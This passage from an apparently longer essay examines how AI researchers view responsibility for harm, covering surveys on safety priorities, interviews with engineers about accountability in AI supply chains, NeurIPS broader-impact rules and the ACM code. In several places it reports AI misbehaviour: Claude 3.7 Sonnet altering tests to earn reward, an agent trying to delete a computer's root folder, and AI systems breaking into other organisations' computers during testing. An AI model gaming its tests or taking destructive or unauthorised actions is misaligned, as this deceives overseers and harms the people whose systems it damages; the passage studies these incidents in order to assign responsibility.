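Those two opinions need not conflict. A researcher may expect a catastrophe from something other than AGI, such as automated weapons or a power grid failure. She may also think that a few specialists should monitor a remote danger. Or she may have agreed with a statement because it sounded respectable, as people taking surveys often do.

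A third of Field's respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name, while 47 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well. Respondents less familiar with the ideas of safety research tended to be less concerned, so Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, teaching researchers these ideas would do much to change their minds.

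The data only weakly support this. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Cause may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, and their opinions barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weaker test than a course would be.

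Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from leading conferences in 2019 and found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety higher priority. The survey described safety research broadly, as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The last part is close to alignment, but a researcher who had never heard of alignment could support safety research just to make systems more robust.

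AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the long-term future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys. It polled authors from major AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and asked nearly identical questions in the first three rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, covers the 2023 round and reports broad agreement among 2,778 respondents that research to reduce the risks of AI deserves higher priority. AI Impacts counted only research whose main aim was to reduce risk rather than improve capability. Unlike Zhang's definition, this one includes policy research but may exclude ordinary work on robustness.

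### Why people who agree do not join in

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, most respondents considered alignment at least a very important problem, but they did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Safety accounts for a small share of AI research papers. In Gates's interviews, people who accepted the argument for alignment were no keener to work on it than those who didn't.

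Researchers can, without hypocrisy, want safety to have a higher priority and still not work on it themselves, because they want a change in how the whole field divides its effort. If two in every hundred researchers work on safety and everyone thinks six should, only four need to move. The other ninety-four can support the change and continue their current work.

A general wish that somebody do the work does not determine who the four will be. If nobody offers them a salary or a research problem that suits their skills, all ninety-eight can truthfully say that somebody should do it. Answering a survey question about priorities commits a researcher to nothing, and the question seldom mentions what the researcher would have to give up. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a professional association for AI, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of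 risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Asking how much of their own time or grant money they would move to that work would be more informative.

Part of the gap may come from the definitions. Under Zhang's description, someone who tests whether an image classifier still works in fog is already doing safety research. She can sincerely call for more safety research, meaning more of the work she already does. If the question were about alignment in particular, she would count among those who agree but do not take part. Survey questions about "safety" as a whole cannot distinguish these cases.

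The weapons question concerned the respondent's own actions rather than the field's priorities. Nearly a third said they would resign or threaten to, which shows that researchers can treat a principle as a personal obligation when a project is specific and their employer would be asking them to contribute. They were still only predicting what they would do. Researchers seldom face such a clear choice over unexpected behaviour. Someone who improves a coding model, for example, is not asked to approve the changes it will make to tests.

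### Who answered

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of these, 5,318 finished it. The team kept completed surveys from respondents who had consented, which left 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Low response rates are common in such surveys. Field estimates about 10% for his own, and O'Donovan and colleagues mention another large survey of AI scientists with a rate of 8%.

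A large sample reduces random error but not bias from self-selection. If the 4,260 were a random sample of researchers, the two-thirds figure would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. For Field's 111, the margin would be about 8 points. But respondents chose to take part, and researchers who think a lot about responsibility may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of all the invited researchers who agree with a statement, and suppose that they are *k* times as likely to respond as those who do not agree. The share of responses in agreement will then be

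*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If the researchers are evenly divided (*p* is one half) and those who agree are twice as likely to respond (*k* is 2), the formula gives two thirds. So UCL's result could have come from an evenly divided group in which 5.7% of those who agreed responded and 2.9% of the rest did. Nobody knows the real value of *k*. It may be below 1, in which case the survey understates agreement.

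AI Impacts took more precautions. Grace explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that the invitations to the first round mentioned only "progress in the field" and offered payment, so people could not easily decide whether to respond based on their opinions about risk. UCL offered no payment. Nearly four times as many people declined the AI Impacts survey as answered it, but they declined without knowing that it would ask about human extinction. Three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached that question.

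The high share of academics is another problem. Only 23% of UCL's respondents worked in industry or government, and 16% of Field's worked in industry. UCL found mostly small differences between sectors. Researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, but Karanam reports that about the same share named existential risk in universities and industry. Still, "industry" includes banks, car makers and start-ups as well as the few companies that train the most capable models. People at those few companies have the most control over how models behave, but the published figures do not separate out their answers.

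### The effect of question wording

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The estimates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A machine that could do every task better than a person could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how the researchers understood the questions.

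In a separate survey, 36% of language researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. According to IFLScience, some of those who disagreed said they would have agreed with milder wording. Similarly, more people might have agreed with Field's statement if it had referred to ordinary faults instead of using the word "catastrophic".

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts most sharply. They object that its 2023 survey treated researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future, asked them for the probability of human extinction, and came from an organisation focused on existential risk. They think this framing reveals very little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint. In October 2025, Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that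 misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was, perhaps partly because AI Impacts had described it too briefly.

The criticism is fair about forecasts, because researchers have no proven ability to predict events decades ahead, and a single probability does not show how little evidence supports it. It is less fair about diversity. In the 2023 survey, 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A question about a single greatest worry would miss this considerable uncertainty within individuals. UCL's open question, however, lets people name concerns that the designers of a survey might not have thought to list.

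Neither criticism has much bearing on the most important result here, that most of the researchers surveyed think safety research deserves higher priority. That is a value judgment, which a researcher can make without forecasting anything. Zhang's team and AI Impacts both found this majority, even though they used different definitions.

People also disagree about the likely direction of the overall bias. The critics of AI Impacts suspect that its surveys exaggerate alarm, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Both could be true, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may therefore expect it to be dangerous.

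### Opinion since the incidents of 2026

Researchers gave nearly all these answers before the events that would now come to mind. Zhang's team ran its survey in 2019. The UCL survey ended in July 2024, before models were trained to reason at length and seven months before Anthropic described the altered tests. The latest AI Impacts round also dates from 2024. Respondents in summer 2024 who thought of AI systems mainly as tools in other people's hands had seen few agents act on their own, and nothing like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

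Expert surveys continued into 2026 but covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's answers, collected between 20 April and 11 May, mainly about the speed and effects of AI progress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports how 272 experts rank the risks. Both surveys came before the July break-in.

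After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility in such cases. Fifty-six per cent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered. Sixty-four per cent wanted companies to be legally liable for the damage.

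YouGov's question separates the company from its employees, but UCL's statement about "the people who create AI systems" does not. The two thirds of researchers who agreed with that statement might also put the company first if asked YouGov's question. They would have a reasonable argument, because a company can delay a release or pay for more tests when a single engineer can't. The engineer still has a duty, since a company can act only through the people who work for it. Someone also has to decide which employee should look for the fault, which neither survey covered.

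## Engineers who build one part of a larger system

Most people who work on an AI product build only part of it. One company may train the model, another may write the software that runs it, and a third may connect it to a customer's records. Researchers have interviewed such engineers about who should deal with harm that the finished system might cause. The engineers usually recognised the harm but tended to think someone else should prevent it.

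The fullest account of these engineers is *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), for which David Gray Widder of Carnegie Mellon University and Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs interviewed 27 people with expertise in AI. The interviewees worked at companies ranging from small start-ups to multinationals, in universities, or on open-source projects. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, paid services, existing contacts and referrals, so the interviews show how some engineers reason but not how common that reasoning is.

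### How modularity moves responsibility away

Modularity means building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. It has been standard practice since the 1970s. A programmer who needs to sort a list uses a ready-made function, and only has to know what goes in and what comes out. Someone else can improve the function without disturbing the rest of the program, and many people can work on different parts at once.

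Widder and Nafus argue that an engineer who doesn't need to know how the neighbouring parts of a system work comes to feel that she doesn't need to know who makes or uses them either. If her part succeeds, more people adopt it for more purposes, and she knows less about each one. She then starts to see harm as a general hazard of AI instead of something her part might contribute to. Someone closer to the final use knows more about it, so it seems natural to leave responsibility for the harm to that person. But that person received the part ready-made and can say that someone else built it.

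One of their examples is a surveillance system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. An academic publishes a method, open-source developers use it to train a model that they give away, and a systems integrator (a company that fits together equipment from several makers) trains the model further at the plant. If the system then misses an intruder in heavy rain, the academic may truthfully say that they never saw the plant, the developers that they never promised the model would work there, and the integrator that it didn't choose the images the model first learned from. This is the problem of many hands, and good software practice makes it worse by encouraging people not to look inside each other's work.

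### Three engineers and the people they held responsible

One academic had developed a general procedure for optimising machine learning models, and was pleased that its applications were "potentially endless". When asked whether any use of it would concern him, he could think only of the general ways people can abuse machine learning. He named nobody in particular as responsible, and thought the trouble would come from someone setting up a system badly. Another participant compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could prevent the harm, since he hadn't made the gun.

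Widder and Nafus object that a better optimisation procedure also makes harmful systems work better. This shows that the academic may contribute to a harm, but not that he deserves blame for it, because he knows nothing about particular users and can't control what they do. His answer would be much weaker if the procedure itself were faulty, for example if it made models less reliable in unusual conditions, because he would be in the best position to find out.

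An engineer in the middle of the chain combined an existing open-source framework with ready-made models to produce demonstrations and speed tests for machine translation. He declined full responsibility for the framework because he hadn't built it. He also expected the next engineer to know about bias in translation and said the "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service.

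This engineer had more control than he suggested. As Widder and Nafus point out, he chose the framework and could have checked it for problems. His reliance on the next engineer is also risky, because people adopt ready-made components to save work. He said there was little interest in the meaning of the translations compared with the performance figures. A client who received only those figures would learn how fast the system was, but not what kinds of mistakes it made.

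The third engineer led a technical team at a company that sold virtual reality services to the defence industry. He was closest to the users and accepted the most responsibility, but he still left part of the problem to his colleagues and part to a supplier. He worried that flaws in the code would make his company look bad, and said that the company vetted its customers. He was glad, though, that programme managers dealt with those customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He also distrusted Facebook, which owned the headset platform that his product depended on.

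Throughout the interviews, participants acknowledged possible harms but said dealing with them was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team. One said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. Another, who studied how customers used the product, said completing the company's ethics assessment was not his role, although he thought someone who talked to customers might do it better than an engineer.

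Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating the facts as he saw them, not making excuses. That is plausible, and it puts some of the responsibility on employers. If a company gives nobody time to look for harm, the harm will go unexamined even if its engineers describe their jobs accurately. But engineers do have some freedom. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Others could still build such a system, but with more work.

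### Passing responsibility to users, clients and data

Engineers also assign responsibility to people outside the production process. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies, whose products included healthcare software and vehicles. All six worried that their systems might behave unpredictably. Most had taken precautions, such as removing functions, using the system only in confined spaces or testing it in a pilot. But they still left the main responsibility to the user, who was supposed to judge the system's suggestions critically.

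Developers can reasonably expect a doctor to question a computer's advice, but Vakkuri and colleagues noticed that the developers also thought users had too little technical knowledge to benefit from details of how the systems worked. One chief technology officer said that the workers at a paper plant did not know what happened inside his company's system and did not need to know. A worker may be able to use a system safely without understanding its neural network, but she can't be its main safeguard unless someone tells her when it tends to fail and what a failure looks like.

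In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) found a wider spread of answers among 21 practitioners in Australia, split evenly between universities, the public sector and private companies. They gave some responsibility to the lawmakers, employers and clients who set the requirements, and some to users and even to the machines. They kept a limited share for themselves because they decided how to carry out their instructions.

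Leaving matters to the client is a problem because the client often has authority without knowledge. One practitioner told Orr and Davis that accountability never came up in discussions with clients because the clients did not know enough about AI to raise it. The practitioner did know enough, and a client can't reasonably accept a risk that nobody has described, so the person who understands the risk has a duty to explain it, even if the client makes the final decision.

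Another practitioner imagined a medical system making a fatal error and defended its developers. In this scenario, they had done a safety analysis and missed the fault "because it is so complicated", not because they were negligent. As with Matthias's lifts, this may excuse a careful analyst who missed one fault, but not the people who decided to use such a complicated system where an error could kill someone.

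*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a more recent study by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, includes developers who wanted their profession to accept more responsibility. The researchers conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before most commercial agents existed. One developer thought responsibility for bias was spread among many people, but added that only those who understood the data pipeline could remove the bias. Another said developers could not "blindly close our eyes" and blame whatever data had gone into the system.

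Interviewees most often blamed the data. This is often a correct explanation of bias, since a model trained on biased records may reproduce the bias. But people collected the records, chose to train on them, and decided how thoroughly to check the result, so they are responsible for it. The explanation also doesn't fit every kind of unexpected behaviour. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to alter tests because people had designed a reward that it could obtain by cheating.

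### Located accountability and three remedies

Widder and Nafus look for a standard that does not require every engineer to foresee everything. They borrow the idea of "located accountability" from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology. Everyone sees a system from a particular position and knows only part of it. Each person is therefore responsible for what she can see and change from that position, and for her dealings with her suppliers and the people who use her work.

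The translation engineer's case shows what this would mean in practice. He could not know what every client would do with his component, but he knew that his tests measured performance and did little to check meaning. He could have told the next engineer so, and asked the makers of the framework what faults they knew about, without needing a view of the whole system.

Under this idea, engineers with only partial control also have some responsibility. Engineers often ask whether they fully control how others use their work, and if they don't, they conclude that they have no duty. Widder and Nafus suggest asking instead what a design makes easier or harder. The team that removed the face recognition tools could not prevent misuse, but it could make misuse harder.

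Widder and Nafus propose three ways to change how engineers work. The easiest is to accept modularity and assign duties more clearly. A manager would decide which questions belong to engineers and which to sales, legal or design staff. A model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limitations, would accompany the model, and each company that adapted the model would add what it had learned. This would spare engineers questions they can't answer. But Widder and Nafus think it would still exclude the people the system affects and leave the most awkward problems to journalists and regulators.

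Companies could also strengthen the connections between the parts. Customers would ask suppliers where their data came from and what was wrong with their models, and contracts would oblige the suppliers to answer. Buyers of physical goods already ask such questions. Developers would hear about past incidents and discuss them openly at work. But some companies have reasons to keep quiet. Widder and Nafus cite research on AI start-ups whose founders hid their ethics work from investors, who did not want them to admit limitations.

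The most radical proposal is to reject modularity and build each system for a particular use, together with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus's example is a patient intake form that Mary Gray's team created with community healthcare workers in North Carolina. They met weekly for 19 months and then biweekly for another six. That may be worthwhile for a form that has to suit one community, but it is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a general-purpose model with millions of users.

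Stronger connections look the most useful of the three for dealing with unexpected behaviour. The maker and the user of a component often discover different faults, so each has to tell the other what they find. A customer who followed Anthropic's advice and caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet changing a test file would need a way to report it, and somebody at Anthropic would need to be responsible for reading the report.

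### Why specialisation works in aviation

Modularity cannot be the whole explanation, because all complex engineering depends on specialisation. An airliner contains parts from many suppliers, and nobody expects the maker of a fuel valve to understand the wing, but the valve has to meet a written specification. The company that designs the aircraft has to show a regulator that the assembled machine is safe, and the airline has to maintain it and report certain faults. Medical devices also contain bought-in parts, and the manufacturer that sells the finished device is responsible for its safety. In both industries, the rules require someone to check how the parts work together.

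The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed mostly lacked such an arrangement. This suggests that the main problem is that nobody is responsible for the points where the parts meet, and that engineers could keep modularity if somebody were given that responsibility. Vakkuri and colleagues' interview with the only healthcare developer in their study partly supports this. The developer worked under strict regulations and felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, but also said that the company thought about ethics "even less" because the rules were already so clear. Rules can make people deal with known hazards without giving them much reason to look for new ones.

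The comparison with aviation is limited. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and backup arrangements that help people in other industries isolate and correct a failure. This is consistent with Widder and Nafus's claim, because engineers treat trained models as separate parts even though the models' behaviour does not separate so neatly. For instance, companies increasingly train one model on the output of another. Many different inputs can lead to the same output, so an investigator may be unable to trace a fault to a single source.

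An aircraft maker can rely on a valve's specification to know how the valve will behave at a given pressure. Nobody can yet write as complete a specification for a language model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model therefore has more reason to test the assembled system, and the supplier has more reason to tell the company about every fault it knows of.

### Whether the finding applies to unexpected behaviour

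Most of the harms that Widder and Nafus's participants discussed were bias or misuse. Having built only one part of a system is a fairly good defence when someone misuses it. But neither that defence nor the division of moral labour excuses an engineer from dealing with bad behaviour that a model learned while she was training it.

Some unexpected behaviour appears only when people combine the parts. Widder and Nafus describe a student who was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images. He didn't know how the images were made or what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not easily recognise the limitations of his data. The hospital staff who took the images might have known about these limitations but had no reason to think about how a model would learn from the images. In such cases, the person who combines the parts has the best opportunity to test the result, and therefore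 the strongest duty to do so.

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from interviews with 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. The developers worried about agents that broke their own rules or let small errors accumulate over many steps. One team's agent had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the other files on a computer.

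The developers treated much of this as their own job. Fourteen described checks on whether an agent had completed its task correctly, and seven described requiring a person to approve or revise its actions. They prioritized faults that would make the product perform badly or put off its users. This is a better record than one might expect from the earlier interviews, probably in large part because of commercial pressure to fix faults that customers can see.

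The developers were less willing to take responsibility for faults that began elsewhere. Fifteen of the 35 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their role. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and held the organisation responsible if the agent's behaviour could not be reproduced. Another developer's team had to work around a security weakness in a tool it relied on because the team that had built the tool did not consider the weakness a priority.

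Eight developers also raised the problem of who is accountable for an agent's actions. One worked on a system that combined agents from different teams, which made it hard to say who was responsible when an action failed. They also disagreed about whether to blame users. One saw the agent as a tool and blamed the office worker if it did not work well. Another said that nobody would want to fire an employee for something the agent had done wrong. The second view is fairer when the worker could not have foreseen or prevented the action, and workers often give tasks to an agent so that they don't have to supervise each step.

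Trust in a supplier can also make developers less watchful. One developer ranked a type of error as less worrying because the team used an established method and larger models no longer made that error. That may have been true of those models, but Lee and colleagues also heard that behaviour in live use can differ from behaviour in tests. Confidence in a component is therefore a weak substitute for testing the whole agent.

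Lee and colleagues recruited only people at one company who had already worked on the risks of agents. Developers who had never done such work might accept less responsibility. The interviewees also described their own work, and may have overstated what they did.

### Whether it applies to frontier labs

Widder and Nafus set their study apart from the largest companies, which build and deploy their own systems. Frontier labs are more like those companies than most of the employers in these studies are. A lab trains the model, tests it and sells it directly to the public. When the model behaves unexpectedly because of its training, the lab can't plausibly put the main blame on an outside supplier.

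Labs can still pass responsibility on in two ways. They sell access to their models to other businesses, and can say that those businesses control how the finished product works. This is partly true, but a customer can't retrain the model from scratch or read the full training records. Staff can also leave a problem to another team in the same company, as the developers at IBM did. But IBM is not a frontier lab, and none of these studies reports separately on the people who train the most capable models.

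The important difference is that one management has authority over everyone involved. The people who designed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reward, trained the model and tested it all worked for Anthropic, which could tell them to share what they found. Many organisations use charts that list who is responsible for each stage of a project, who has to approve it and whom to consult. Lee and colleagues mention such charts for training data, model tuning, deployment and monitoring. These charts work well for tasks that people can name in advance. For unexpected behaviour, a lab would also have to give somebody the time and authority to look for faults that the listed tasks don't cover.

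## Conference rules and professional codes that ask authors to consider harm

A company can tell its employees to look for faults in a model, but nobody has that authority over a whole research field. People who wanted AI researchers to consider harm therefore tried to add that duty to rules researchers already followed, namely conference submission rules and professional societies' codes of ethics. In 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS required every author to discuss how the work might affect society. A year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist.

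### The proposal to change peer review

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021; first published in March 2018) proposed using peer review to make computer scientists think about harm. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that papers described only the benefits of new technology, as if doctors wrote about a treatment without mentioning its side effects. Under their proposal, reviewers would require every paper and grant application to consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and to support these claims with evidence.

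They suggested starting with a generous test of what was "reasonable", under which authors should address a harm if it was relevant to their work and had received significant media coverage. If a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, its authors should describe policies or further research that could change the balance. Reviewers should be very critical of grant applications for projects that would probably do more harm than good even with those changes, because, they argued, taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. Conferences should still publish such papers, but universities should treat researchers who repeatedly chose harmful projects much as they treat plagiarists, making it hard for them to get or keep a job.

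Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They also expected some authors to copy standard paragraphs, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

Most of their examples were harms from technology that works, such as automation that eliminates jobs, convincing fake videos, and the energy that blockchains consume. The media test has the same bias. Journalists had written a lot about fake videos by 2018, but they couldn't have covered a fault that nobody had found, so an author who applied the test literally could leave out her own system's unexpected behaviour.

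### What NeurIPS required in 2020

NeurIPS adopted much of the proposal two years later. Its organisers told authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of their work, both positive and negative. They wanted researchers to consider "the consequences of failure" as well as harmful uses, which went beyond Hecht and colleagues' examples. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

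Reviewers had little power to enforce the requirement. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the organisers asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate but did not let them reject a paper solely because of it. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of more than 9,000 submissions, 13 went to the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

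The official instructions were also confusing. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the call for papers warned of rejection on ethical grounds, while an FAQ assured authors that a paper could not be rejected solely for its broader impact statement. Both could be true, since a reviewer could object to the research itself, but a hurried author might conclude that the statement did not matter.

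### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. About 10% of the papers had no real statement. The shortest statement was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

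Length and participation depended heavily on the subject.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Widder and Nafus found a similar pattern in their interviews, where people who made general-purpose tools had the least to say about harm. But three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the conference had told them they did not have to.

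Authors also tended to emphasize benefits over harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for "negative", and synonyms for "strength" appeared about twice as often as those for "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since someone can describe a benefit without using these words. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and noticed the same tendency. Some authors mentioned no harm, and others added one sentence about it at the end.

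### Whether the statements dealt with unexpected behaviour

Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 24% of the statements in their sample discussed bias and fairness, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy and 6% effects on employment. They described misuse by malicious people as a recurring theme but gave no figure for it. Nobody measured how often authors discussed misalignment, where a system fails to do what its designers intended, so the statements can't show whether authors worried more about that or about misuse.

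Robustness is the closest of these categories to unexpected behavior, but it is a poor substitute. Authors often mentioned robustness as a selling point because their method made systems more reliable. The category also includes resistance to attacks in which someone deliberately feeds a system misleading data. An author could write about robustness at length without considering whether a system might pursue the wrong goal.

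In the word counts that Ashurst and colleagues published, "safety" occurred 202 times, so at most 11% of the statements used the word. "Privacy" occurred twice as often. Use of "safety" is only a possible sign of concern, since authors could describe a misbehaving system without the word or use it only to praise their own method.

A few authors did describe the problem. One group, writing about learning from people's preferences, warned that a designer who chose an inappropriate target could cause "unexpected behavior in the real world". This is essentially what happened when Anthropic rewarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet for passing tests. Another group wrote that practitioners may struggle to predict how an algorithm will behave once they deploy it. Researchers therefore knew about the hazard in 2020, which makes it harder for anyone who designed a reward later to say they were surprised.

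Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at whom authors held responsible for preventing harm. In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who should act, naming themselves, other researchers, policymakers, or the practitioners and companies closer to deployment. In another 7%, they recommended a precaution without indicating who should take it. The study does not break down the 24%, so it is unclear how many authors took responsibility themselves.

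### How researchers felt about the requirement

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. They advertised the survey through social media and research mailing lists, so the respondents were probably people with opinions about the subject.

The vast majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90% did not know how reviewers were supposed to judge it. Even so, 43% were confident that theirs was good enough.

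Respondents were divided over the requirement. Of all respondents, 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame it. One called the requirement a burden on "already overworked researchers", and another remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Supporters valued having to think about the effects of their work. Several respondents felt unqualified to do so, and 92% said examples would have helped.

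The complaint about qualifications is fair for many social effects, since a specialist in optimisation has no training in forecasting unemployment. The complaint is much weaker for unexpected behaviour, because the person who designed a training method usually knows more than anyone else about where it fails. Prunkl and colleagues similarly argue that AI researchers are well placed to identify technical limitations and risks. NeurIPS asked authors the hardest question, about effects on society in general, and gave them little reason to discuss unexpected behaviour, which they could have assessed well.

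### The checklist and the rules for 2026

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers consulted authors and replaced the separate statement with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist covered research practices such as making results reproducible, and included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page to compensate, but authors could use it for other material.

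The checklist spread to other conferences. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main language-processing conferences, based much of its checklist on the NeurIPS version. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), those conferences now publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Any reader can then compare an author's answers with the work.

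The checklist is still compulsory at NeurIPS, which warns that it will reject papers without review if the checklist is missing. NeurIPS (2026) confirms in its handbook for authors and reviewers that authors need not write a section on broader impacts but should still consider negative ones. The handbook also contains a code of ethics. Under "safety", authors should consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could injure or kill people through its "direct application, side effects, or potential misuse". Under "security", they should consider whether applications could cause serious accidents, and take concrete steps to protect against that risk. These provisions cover unexpected behaviour more directly than Hecht and colleagues' examples.

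The word "foreseeable" in the NeurIPS rule is vague enough to let authors avoid some of what it requires. The rule requires very little if the word refers to particular incidents, such as which test a coding agent will alter, and much more if it refers to known kinds of failure, such as reward hacking, which is the more sensible reading.

NeurIPS has heavier penalties than it did in 2020. It can withdraw a published paper, inform an author's employer and bar the author from future conferences. But these penalties apply to violations of the code, and an author who considers a risk briefly and reaches a careless conclusion may not have violated it.

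Conference rules don't apply to work that companies never submit. OpenAI submitted the GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS, so it had to write a broader impact statement. Anthropic published the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, so its own staff decided how much to disclose. Hecht and colleagues anticipated this gap and wanted technology journalists to question companies as reviewers would question authors. Journalists can ask what a company knows about a model's faults, but they can't stop the release if the answer is inadequate.

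### Whether a form teaches reflection or replaces it

Supporters of impact statements hope that researchers who have to write one every year will start to think about harm while they can still change a project. They don't claim that writing a statement prevents harm by itself. Prunkl and colleagues add that the statements could give policymakers early warning and show which risks researchers agree on. Some theorists wrote a statement when they could have opted out, which is modest evidence that people will make some effort when asked.

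Critics think that filling in a form lets researchers stop thinking about harm. Prunkl and colleagues, who take both sides seriously, worry that authors may treat ethics as a box to tick after the real work. A statement that leaves out the main risk may also falsely reassure readers. A British funding body ran into this problem when it tried asking nanoscience researchers applying for grants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. They later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

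Neither side can prove its case from the NeurIPS statements. NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were nearly finished, so few authors could have changed their plans, and it abandoned the format before they could try again. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviewing researchers about whether writing a statement had affected what they studied next, which would be a better test than measuring the length of the statements.

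The critics are probably right about forms that nobody reads. The seven conditionally accepted papers are more encouraging, because someone with relevant knowledge examined the work and the authors had to change something before they could publish. A specific question about unexpected behaviour could work the same way. If conferences asked authors what their system did that they had not intended, and how they had looked for it, an ordinary technical reviewer could check the answers.

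### The ACM code and an experiment on its effect

Professional codes apply to a person's whole working life rather than to a single paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its first code in 1972 and revised it in 2018. Under the revised code, members should take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess them frequently while the system is in use, or not deploy it.

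The ACM code requires computing professionals to keep checking an unpredictable system or not deploy it. This duty is clearer than anything in the NeurIPS checklist, and it contrasts with Matthias's view that unpredictability excuses the manufacturer.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half learned that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that it followed the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, based partly on real cases, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

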